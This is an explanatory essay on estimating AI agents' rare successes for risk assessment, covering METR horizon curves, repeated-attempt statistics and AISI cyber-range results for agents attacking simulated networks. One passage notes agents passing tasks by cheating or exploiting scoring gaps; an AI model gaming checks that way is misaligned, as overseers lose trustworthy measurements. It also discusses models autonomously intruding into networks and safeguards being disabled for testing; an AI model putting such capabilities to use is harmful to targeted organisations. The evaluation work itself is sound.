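An attacker who must hit one particular target is less constrained if they can switch agents. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the 250 tasks at least once in four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, also given four attempts, solved another 17, bringing the total to 215, or 86 percent. Opus 5.5 and two other leading agents, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon, together solved 226. One agent can often solve a task that another never does, so testing a single agent can understate what a determined attacker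 could do with several.

### A typical task or a random one

Differences between tasks also complicate the success level of a single attempt. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly picked task of that length.

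The two horizons differ because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of one-hour task, and an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on the typical kind, 99 percent on an easier kind and 10 percent on a harder kind. Its chance on a random task is the average, 63 percent. This is below 80 percent because a rate that high can rise only a little on easier tasks but can fall a lot on harder ones. The agent therefore needs shorter tasks to reach 80 percent on a random one. At 50 percent, the gains on easier tasks and the losses on harder ones cancel, so the two horizons agree. Moss estimates that they differ about tenfold at 80 percent.

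The effect reverses at low success levels, which matter more for risk. If the chance of success is 20 percent on typical tasks, 90 percent on easier ones and 1 percent on harder ones, the average is 37 percent. The easier tasks raise the average, so the random-task horizon is longer than the typical-task horizon.

The size of the reversal follows from symmetry. In Moss's model, task difficulty is spread symmetrically around its average on a logarithmic scale, and the success curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon equals the ratio of the 20% horizon to the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours on both typical and random tasks, but an 80% horizon of five hours on typical tasks and half an hour on random ones. Its 20% horizon is then 20 hours on typical tasks and 200 hours on random ones. Someone who considered only typical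 tasks would underestimate by a factor of ten the length of task that an attacker with many targets could attempt at a 20% success rate.

Whether METR's published horizons need such a correction depends on which kind they are. Moss wrote that METR computes roughly the typical kind and so overstates 80% horizons by about an order of magnitude. A METR researcher disagreed in the comments, arguing that METR's fit pools every attempt at tasks of about an hour, both easy and hard, and so comes closer to the random-task average. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed. Moss then accepted that the original description was wrong, but did not accept that METR's fit gives the random-task horizon. A later update to the post added newer models and extra plots but left the original claim in place.

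METR's side has the better argument. Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon by the success rate averaged over tasks of a given length, and a curve fitted to pooled attempts estimates that average as long as its shape is about right. The numerical evidence is less clear. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the METR researcher compared 80% horizons of 110 minutes for Moss's typical task, 42 minutes for METR's fit and 5 minutes for Moss's random task. On a logarithmic scale, METR's figure is closer to the typical-task horizon, although its fit is meant to estimate the random-task one. But Barry's own model, which also estimates the random-task horizon, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, so Moss's 5 minutes may be too low.

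Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. If difficulty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a spread of that size produces at most a fourfold gap between the two 80% horizons. The rest of the tenfold gap must come from another part of the model, perhaps the slope, which Moss lets vary from task to task.

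Some of the spread is also measurement error, since a task that looks unusually hard for its length may just take humans longer than estimated. Barry points out that Moss includes tasks whose human times are only estimates, and METR (2026) finds that one in five such estimates is off by more than a factor of four. Errors of that size would account for nearly half of the variance that Moss attributes to difficulty on those tasks.

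The distinction still holds despite these objections, and an attacker who can choose among many targets faces something closer to random tasks than typical ones. But METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, so multiplying its 20% horizon by ten to allow for the easy ones would count them twice.

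## Reading a horizon at levels other than 50 percent

METR's formula converts an agent's 50% horizon and slope into a horizon at any success level, so someone whose harm argument requires a 10% or 1% horizon can easily calculate one. However, the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Several curves agree fairly well at middle success levels, where METR has plenty of results, but diverge at low levels, where it has few or none.

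The table compares three of them. Each number is the horizon at that level as a multiple of the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 0.10 | 10 | 39 | about 2,100 |
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 0.15 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 23 |

The logistic row uses METR's formula, in which the multiple is (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With a slope β of 0.6, the exponent is 1.67. At the 80, 20, 10 and 1 percent levels, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, 4, 9 and 99, respectively. Raising these numbers to the power 1.67 gives the multiples in the row.

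The second row assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human time. Its success rate then halves every time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, h:

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Taking natural logarithms gives t/h = ln(p) / ln(1/2). For the 10% horizon, this ratio is 2.303 / 0.693, or 3.3. It is 0.32 for the 80% horizon, 2.3 for the 20% horizon and 6.6 for the 1% horizon.

The Weibull curve, which statisticians use for the lifetimes of people and machines, lets the failure rate change with length. It adds a shape, k, to the previous equation:

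p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Raising each number in the second row to the power 1/k gives t/h. When k is 0.6, that power is 1.67, so 3.3 becomes 7.4 and 6.6 becomes 23.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 20% horizon is therefore between 28 and 120 hours, and its 1% horizon between about 80 and 25,000 hours, depending on the curve used to relate success rate to task length. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 1% range runs from about two weeks of work to more than twelve years.

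The gap is so wide because, at low success rates, success falls much faster with task length under a constant failure rate than on the logistic curve. Under a constant failure rate, adding 40 hours to a task lowers Opus 4.6's success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, while on the logistic curve the same drop requires a task more than 50 times as long.

An analyst can also fix the task length and read off the success rate. For a task of 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work, the logistic curve gives Opus 4.6 a 17 percent chance of success, the Weibull curve 3.5 percent, and the constant-failure curve about one chance in 15,000. An attacker making independent attempts would need four for an even chance of succeeding at least once under the logistic curve, 20 under the Weibull curve, and nearly 11,000 under the constant-failure curve.

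### Where the curves come from

METR chose the logistic curve, while Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed the constant failure rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) treats a task as a chain of steps in which failing any one step fails the whole task. Doubling the length of the chain squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a task has a 25 percent chance of completing one twice as long. The 50% horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive element, except that it is measured in the time the task takes a human.

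This model is simpler than METR's because it uses one parameter per agent instead of two, and in 2025 it fitted the data about as well by eye. It implies that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 within the margin of error. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 0.10, which is much harder to reconcile with a constant rate.

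Even in 2025, the constant-failure-rate model didn't fit human performance. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but METR's chart showed them succeeding on more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the chart mixed people of different ability.

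In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with Weibull curves. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, so success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. The refit changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he recommends the Weibull curve over the constant rate for estimating a 99% or a 10% horizon. He puts the typical shape at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Zhao, summarising the same refit, gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. A shape of 0.9 would lower the Weibull multiple for the 1% horizon from 23 to about 8, so the choice of shape matters nearly as much as the choice of curve.

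Ord interpreted the result as showing that an agent's risk of failure declines as it works through a task, but Zhao showed that this cannot be inferred from the curve alone. A horizon can be calculated without resolving that dispute, because the calculation uses only the height of the curve at each task length.

It is unclear whether the Weibull curve is preferable to METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that the two fit similarly, with the logistic slightly ahead. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull as the more plausible curve before seeing any data, but concludes that nobody knows which is right. Ord is mainly concerned with high reliability, where Hamilton's Weibull fits put the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic figure. The same uncertainty applies at low success rates, where it matters more to anyone worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

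### What happens when METR changes the fit

In a METR sensitivity study from March 2026, Barry refitted 20 models with eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One gives every model the same slope. Another caps success at 99.5 percent, on the grounds that people also make mistakes on trivial tasks. Others replace the logistic with a Weibull curve or with one that approaches 0 and 100 percent much more slowly. Four, including a rolling average, assume no particular formula.

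To compare them, Barry hid one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to a model's remaining results, and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones. The version with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. The Weibull, METR's own logistic and several others did slightly worse, with similar errors to one another. This test couldn't show which curve is right about rare successes on very long tasks, because METR had no tasks that long.

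Reasonable alternative fits lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. Barry considers these changes smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is often a factor of two in either direction. Most of the fits also stay within METR's published confidence intervals, though these are very wide.

The choice of curve is therefore a tolerable problem at 50 and 80 percent. The next table extends some of the same fits to lower success rates for Opus 4.6. The 50 and 80 percent horizons come from METR's results, with some calculated from the percentage changes it reports. The 10 and 1 percent horizons come from extending each curve with the formulas above.

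| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% | 80% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12 hours | 1 h 10 min | 470 hours | 25,000 hours |
| Logistic, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | 2 hours | about 100 hours | about 1,200 hours |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1 h 36 min | 115 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Logistic, adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 1 h 16 min | 130 hours | 2,900 hours |
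| Weibull | 11 hours | 1 h 8 min | 130 hours | 500 hours |

For Opus 4.6, METR's logistic and the Weibull curve give almost the same 50% and 80% horizons, but their 1% horizons differ by a factor of 50. (The Weibull fit has a shape of about 0.5, a little flatter than the 0.6 in the first table.) METR's published fit also gives a 10% horizon about four times as long as any of the others. Putting METR's two numbers into the formula is therefore likely to overstate how long a task the model can complete one time in ten, although all of the 10% horizons are well beyond the longest task METR gave it.

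### How easy tasks affect the hardest ones

The strangest result is in the second row of that table, where counting a few failures on very short tasks as successes lowers the agent's 10% horizon from 470 hours to about 100, even though the change makes its record strictly better.

This happens because METR fits the curve by choosing the slope and 50 percent horizon that make the observed passes and failures most probable. That is equivalent to minimizing a total penalty, where each result adds minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure adds 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50 percent chance of success, but 6.9 if it predicted 99.9 percent. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore affect the fit more than many results on harder ones.

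For Opus 4.6, a curve with a slope of about 0.9 and a 50% horizon of 9 hours predicts roughly one failure in 300 attempts at one-minute tasks, while a curve with a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours predicts one in 50. If the agent fails easy tasks more often than the steeper curve predicts, perhaps because it misread an instruction, the fitting procedure produces the flatter curve.

The logistic curve is symmetric on METR's logarithmic scale, so flattening it at the easy end flattens it equally at the hard end. On METR's fit, the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 12 hours divided by 2,100, or about 20 seconds, and its 1% horizon is 12 hours multiplied by 2,100, or about twelve years of work. The 1% horizon therefore depends partly on how often the agent fails tasks that take less than a minute.

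Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If METR overestimates how long some tasks take and underestimates others, hard and easy tasks get mixed along the horizontal axis, and success appears to fall more gradually with length than it really does. The longest times in the set are also likely to be overestimates, since the most extreme values in noisy data usually are.

Barry estimated the size of the problem by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36 percent and raised the 80% horizon slightly (fourth row of the table). Barry treats these figures as rough and couldn't rule out a reduction in the 50% horizon anywhere from zero to 60 percent. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

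An error that changes every human time by the same factor matters less for this purpose. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. All horizons would move together, however, so the multiples in the first table would stay the same. Random errors change the slope, so they distort horizons most at levels far from 50 percent.

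A few tasks can also shift the whole curve. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and when Barry left them out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of other models mostly changed by 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of the drop came from machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate. But extending the curve fitted to the private tasks gives a 10% horizon of roughly 210 hours, less than half the 10% horizon for the full set.

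### The end of the task set

Every figure of 100 hours or more in these tables is extrapolated, because the Time Horizon 1.1 set has no tasks over 30 hours. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 still has a success rate of about 37 percent at 30 hours, so its horizon at any lower success rate is longer than any task it was given.

Under METR's equation, the lowest success level that a set of tasks up to 30 hours long can reach for an agent is 1 / (1 + (30/h)^β), where h is the agent's 50% horizon in hours and β is the slope. With a slope of 0.6, this minimum is about 12 percent for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, 37 percent for a horizon of 12 hours, and 50 percent for a horizon of 30 hours. The set therefore provides the least information about the rare successes of the most capable agents, which are the ones most likely to feature in an argument about harm.

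The usable range is narrower still. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. With a slope of 0.6, a 20% horizon passes 16 hours once the 50% horizon reaches about 95 minutes, and a 10% horizon does so once the 50% horizon reaches 25 minutes. Frontier agents passed both points long ago, so their 10% and 20% horizons are unreliable if the warning holds at every success level, as it should when the missing tasks are the same.

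METR has since started to fill the gap with its November 2026 update, which adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 30-hour limit therefore applies to the original set, but the published slopes that people are likely to put into the formula also come from that set. The human times for the added tasks are estimates, so noise is again a problem among the longest tasks, where it matters most for horizons at low success rates.

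Adding more long tasks would help only if the fitted curve could change shape to match the results on them. In a January 2026 METR note, Kwa warned that the 80% horizon isn't independent of the 50% horizon, and the same applies to the 20% horizon. Worse results on easy tasks can lengthen the 20% horizon, so a rise in it isn't necessarily separate evidence that models occasionally succeed at longer tasks than before.

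Kwa recommends a more flexible curve, a spline, to anyone who wants horizons far from 50 percent and has a large enough benchmark. A spline joins several short curves, so it can fit the easy and the hard tasks separately while still falling as tasks get longer. METR did not use one because it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters, and because reproducing its results takes about 300,000 separate fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

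Kwa's conditions for measuring a 99% horizon are hundreds of diverse tasks of each length and almost no faulty ones. The conditions for a 1% horizon are nearly the same, because successes would be as rare as failures are at 99%. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. An agent with a true success rate of 1% on such tasks would probably fail all 31 if it attempted each once.

Broken tasks that nobody can pass make a 99% horizon unreliable, while a 1% horizon is unreliable when an agent can pass tasks without doing the work, because the scoring program has a gap or the agent finds a way to cheat. Suppose an agent can pass 2 percent of tasks this way at every length. Its measured success rate never falls below 2 percent, so it has no 1% horizon, however incapable it is.

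The distortion shrinks quickly at higher success-rate levels. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, false passes on 2 percent of tasks would lengthen the 10% horizon by about 45 percent, the 20% horizon by about 19 percent and the 50% horizon by 7 percent. These figures assume that the evaluator reads the horizon directly from the measured success rates, without refitting the curve.

METR's existing review of suspicious runs may be enough for a 50% horizon. For a 1% horizon, reviewers would have to catch nearly every false pass on the long tasks, since a few missed ones could outnumber the genuine successes. They would also have to avoid rejecting unorthodox solutions that worked, because an attacker wouldn't care whether a solution was orthodox. METR also checks whether the agent had enough compute to finish, which matters because cutting off attempts that would have succeeded lowers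 an already small measured success rate.

### Why ten times longer isn't always equally harder

All three curves in the first table assume that multiplying human time by a given factor adds the same amount of difficulty at any task length, so the 10% horizon is always the same multiple of the 50% horizon for a given slope or shape. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating from the data how human time converts into difficulty for AI systems. They fitted one flexible conversion curve to all 26 models. In a second version, they also allowed individual tasks and families of related tasks to be harder or easier than their length suggests.

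The average difficulty of tasks for AI systems rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Where the curve of success rate against task length is flat, a small change in the success level can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent succeeds on 52 percent of two-minute tasks and 48 percent of 30-minute tasks. Its 52 percent horizon is two minutes and its 48 percent horizon is 30 minutes, so lowering the level by four percentage points multiplies the horizon by 15. Where the curve is steep, even a large change in the level barely changes the horizon.

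Most of the improvement from the refit came from models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. This stretch matters little for today's strongest models, for which Nguyen and Fithian's two fits and their logistic baseline nearly coincide. But the strongest models' horizons at low success rates lie beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the steady relationship between task length and difficulty should continue there. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 300 hours, an agent that succeeds on 37 percent of 30-hour tasks might do almost as well on tasks ten times longer, and its 20% horizon would then be far longer than the 120 hours on METR's curve. If difficulty rises steeply instead, that horizon could be only just above 30 hours.

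Nguyen and Fithian also test the refit's horizon at one particular success level, using a score that depends only on where the horizon falls. For a 10 percent horizon, the penalty would be 0.9 for each success on a task longer than the horizon and 0.1 for each failure on a shorter one, so if the horizon were too short, the score would penalise it for missing rare successes. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from fits to the other four. Both versions of their refit scored better than the logistic baseline on all 12 measures, including those for the 50 and 80 percent horizons.

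None of those measures tests a horizon at 20 percent or below. In a plot of scores at every level, the refit does better almost consistently above about 40 percent, but Nguyen and Fithian report no such advantage at lower levels. Their data also include no tasks longer than 30 hours, so they can check a low-level horizon only for agents weak enough that it falls within 30 hours. To learn how often a frontier agent succeeds at 100-hour tasks, an evaluator has to give it some 100-hour tasks, and can then count the successes without fitting a curve.

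## Testing for rare successes directly

If a harm argument concerns ransomware attacks on small companies, an evaluator can build several simulated company networks, let an agent attack each one many times, and count how often it succeeds. The evaluator doesn't need to fit a curve or estimate how long the attack would take a human. But the count applies only to the simulated networks and to real ones that resemble them, so the simulations have to closely match the harm argument, including the attacker's initial access, the defences in place and the damage that counts as success.

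The evaluator also needs more than one network, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, as Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also found in *Beyond pass@1*. If the agent fails three hundred times against one network, that network may simply have no weakness the agent can use.

### What a run of failures rules out

An agent that fails every attempt may have a success rate of zero or one that is merely low. If its success rate is p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5 percent:

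upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

METR runs each agent about six times per task, so an agent with a 39 percent chance of success on each attempt would still fail every attempt on about one task in twenty.

If all n attempts fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3/n when n is above about 30. This approximation is known as the rule of three. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses it to decide when a problem is beyond a language model, and sets the limit at 2.3 percent, the bound after 128 failures. That limit is too high for many arguments about harm, because an attacker who makes 30 independent attempts at a 2.3 percent success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

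The evaluator always needs more attempts than the attacker. Suppose the attacker can make n attempts, and the evaluator wants 95 percent confidence that their chance of at least one success is below q. The number of failures required is

n × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

This is 4.3 times the attacker's number of attempts for a q of 50 percent, and 58 times for a q of 5 percent. Ruling out a 5 percent chance of success for an attacker with 100 attempts therefore takes about 5,800 consecutive failures.

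Testing for rare successes directly is expensive when tasks are long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for agents to attack without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

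At those prices, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000 with the newer model and $129,000 with the older one. Running them one after another would take more than six months with the newer model, though an evaluator could run many copies of the range at once. The 5,800 attempts would cost about $1 million with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $17,000 for the attacker's 100. Failed attempts may cost more than successful ones, since an agent that doesn't finish can keep going until its budget runs out. A government could afford testing on this scale for one network, but would struggle to afford it for dozens of tasks at every model release.

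### Estimating low rates with fewer attempts

Testing a long task in parts lets an evaluator estimate a low success rate with fewer attempts. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) did this with Google's Gemini 1.0 models. Its milestone method splits a task into ordered stages, starts the agent from a prepared position at the beginning of each, and multiplies the estimated success rates. If an agent has a 10 percent chance at each of four stages, it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who ran 100 attempts at each stage would expect about ten successes per stage, enough to estimate that rate, while the same 400 attempts at the whole task would almost certainly produce none.

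The method also gives much lower upper bounds when everything fails. The ten failures at each of four milestones that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed came from this evaluation. Phuong and colleagues had used them to put the chance of completing the task in one try below 1 in 2,700, at a 97.5 percent level. Forty failures at the complete task would have excluded only rates above about 9 percent at the same confidence. (The comparison is approximate, because the first figure comes from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates at a milestone as equally likely.)

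Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming that the agent must pass these particular milestones in this particular order. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on ten tasks that agents could solve often enough to check the estimates. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone, mostly with GPT-4o.

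When Højmark and colleagues counted a complete run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the method's 97.5 percent interval contained the true rate on all but one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten, and the method consistently underestimated it because agents were reaching the answer by routes the milestones left out. They had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, and they expect a larger bias on complex work such as debugging a big codebase. The second way of counting is the relevant one for risk, because an attacker cares only about the outcome.

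Multiplying the milestone success rates can give a wrong estimate even when there is only one route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a single hidden factor decides every attempt, so the agent either succeeds at every milestone or fails at every one. If that factor is favourable 10 percent of the time, the agent completes two milestones 10 percent of the time, but multiplying the rates gives 1 percent.

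Even with milestones, a strong guarantee can require many trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many failures it would take to conclude, with 97.5 percent confidence, that someone making a million attempts has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones. It would take about 1,200 failures if each one erases all progress, but 16 million if progress is kept.

Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, expert best-of-N, for tasks that an agent can't complete even in parts. At each step the agent produces N possible next actions, and software ranks them by how probable the model considers them. A human expert picks the first one that would make progress. If that is the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

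1 / (i × (i + 1))

Picking the first action therefore halves the estimate, and picking the third divides it by twelve. These factors add up to 1 across all positions, like probabilities, but they aren't based on how often the agent would choose a useful action by itself. Suppose an agent makes ten good choices in a row without help. The expert picks the first option every time, so the method estimates the agent's success rate at (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 percent.

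Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated the true success rate on every task and that its estimates were only weakly related to the true rates. They consider it unreliable for safety decisions. It can still reveal rare behaviour, because an expert can steer an agent into situations it would seldom reach alone. However, someone has to read several options at every step.

Both methods err by underestimating risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. By contrast, the forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) overestimates risk more often than it underestimates it. A model may occasionally give a harmful answer to a request it nearly always refuses. The method estimates the chance of this separately for each request in a small sample, then uses the ten highest estimates to predict the highest chance in a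 much larger set.

The prediction relies on a regular pattern in how the highest probability of a harmful answer rises with the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in a hundred produces a harmful answer with probability 10^−4, and the worst in a thousand with probability 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst in 10,000 has a probability of 10^−2.25, or about 0.6 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 2 percent.

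Jones and colleagues tested this by requesting instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest chance for any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample, were too low 72 percent of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

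The method is suited to assessing the risk from an attacker who can try many targets, since the easiest target then matters most. Applying it to agents would be much harder. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without generating any text. An evaluator cannot do this for a long intrusion and would have to run each task repeatedly. Running 100 tasks 100 times each, at $168 per attempt, would cost $1.7 million and would still produce no successes on most tasks with a success rate of 1 in 1,000. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their approach when it fails.

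### What one success in ten shows

However many times an agent fails a task, it may still be able to do it, and a single genuine success proves that it can. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, for example, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

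In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts (CAISI, 2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives earlier results for GPT-5.5 and for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which also attacked Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The intervals below assume independent attempts.

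| Model and range | Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the success rate | Result with a 50% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 | 0.25–45% | Fail |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 | 7–65% | Fail |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 | 26–88% | Pass |
| Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 | 7–65% | Fail |

With a 50 percent pass mark, Kimi K3 gets the same result as a model that never completes the first step. But CAISI concluded from the one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The average would not have shown this either, because the average attempt reached only step 17.

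If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 percent, an attacker who tries it once on each of ten similar networks has a 65 percent chance of getting through at least one. Across the interval for the success rate, that chance ranges from 2.5 percent to over 99 percent. The ten test attempts showed that the attack is possible, but they were far too few to estimate how often it works.

Ten attempts were also too few to tell with much confidence whether a model meets a 50 percent pass mark. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would succeed three times or fewer in ten about 17 percent of the time, so GPT-5.5 may have missed the mark by chance.

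The Last Ones is easier than many real networks in ways that favour repeated attempts. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also built a route through the network for agents to find.

An evaluator may never see a stage at which success is rare. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a range with no planted route. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Eleven successes in a row imply a success rate of at least 76 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A 10 percent pass mark would have given no earlier warning on this range than a 50 percent one, because no tested model scored between the two.

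Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two facts that complicate the comparison: a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and no security team was responding to them.

### Compute budgets and elicitation

A success rate also depends on how much computing each attempt can use. AISI normally caps each task at 2.5 million tokens when it measures cyber horizons, so that it can compare models over time. With that cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that AISI expected to take people over eight hours. Without the cap, it also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. AISI says that success rates without the cap are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

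Larger budgets help on the cyber ranges too. In a comparison of seven models, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget required no particular technical skill. In AISI's separate tests on shorter tasks, agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only with larger budgets.

When a model never succeeds in a test, the upper bound on its success rate applies only to the token budget tested. Three hundred failures without a success at 10 million tokens may rule out a 1 percent success rate at that budget, but the rate could still be 20 percent at 100 million tokens.

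An attacker with a fixed amount of money can choose between many short attempts and fewer long ones. Suppose an agent succeeds 0.5 percent of the time with 10 million tokens and 10 percent of the time with 100 million. A billion tokens is enough for 100 short attempts or ten long ones. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 39 percent with the short attempts and 65 percent with the long ones. An evaluator who tested only short attempts would underestimate the risk, even if they measured the success rate of those attempts perfectly. If the long attempts succeeded only 2 percent of the time, the short ones would be the better choice.

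In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) argues that a score at a single spending level is a sufficient summary for most purposes only if scores stop rising at a fairly low level of spending. If scores keep rising, an evaluator can report success rates at several budgets, up to the most that the attacker in the harm argument could afford.

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, can also raise a low success rate, for example through better prompts or improvements to the software that lets the model act. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with different prompting, or with more time or tokens. The model can also change between releases. AISI's Mythos Preview results came from a newer version than the one it had tested before, and only the newer version completed Cooling Tower.

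In guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) advises evaluators who have several versions of a model or its software to use the one that performs best. This is sensible for estimating risk, but choosing the best score from small samples exaggerates the success rate. Suppose five versions all have a true success rate of 10 percent, and an evaluator tries each one ten times. There is a 78 percent chance that at least one succeeds twice or more, which would suggest a rate of 20 percent or higher. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a version first and then estimating its success rate from new attempts.

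Safeguards also affect success rates, because a model that refuses to help with an attack will fail however capable it is. AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. Those success rates apply to someone who can get the models without safeguards, perhaps by stealing them, and may be far too high for an ordinary customer. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so its one success in ten is a better guide to what an ordinary user could achieve. Moonshot was also planning to release the model for anyone to download, which would let attackers retry on their own computers with no provider watching.

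## Turning a success level into a threshold-crossing date

An evaluator can name a task length in advance as a sign of risk and then ask when agents will reach it. That threshold-crossing date depends on the success level, because agents reach any given length at 20 percent success before they reach it at 80. If horizons at every level double at the same pace, one multiplication converts a date at one level into a date at another:

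shift in date = doubling time × log2(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

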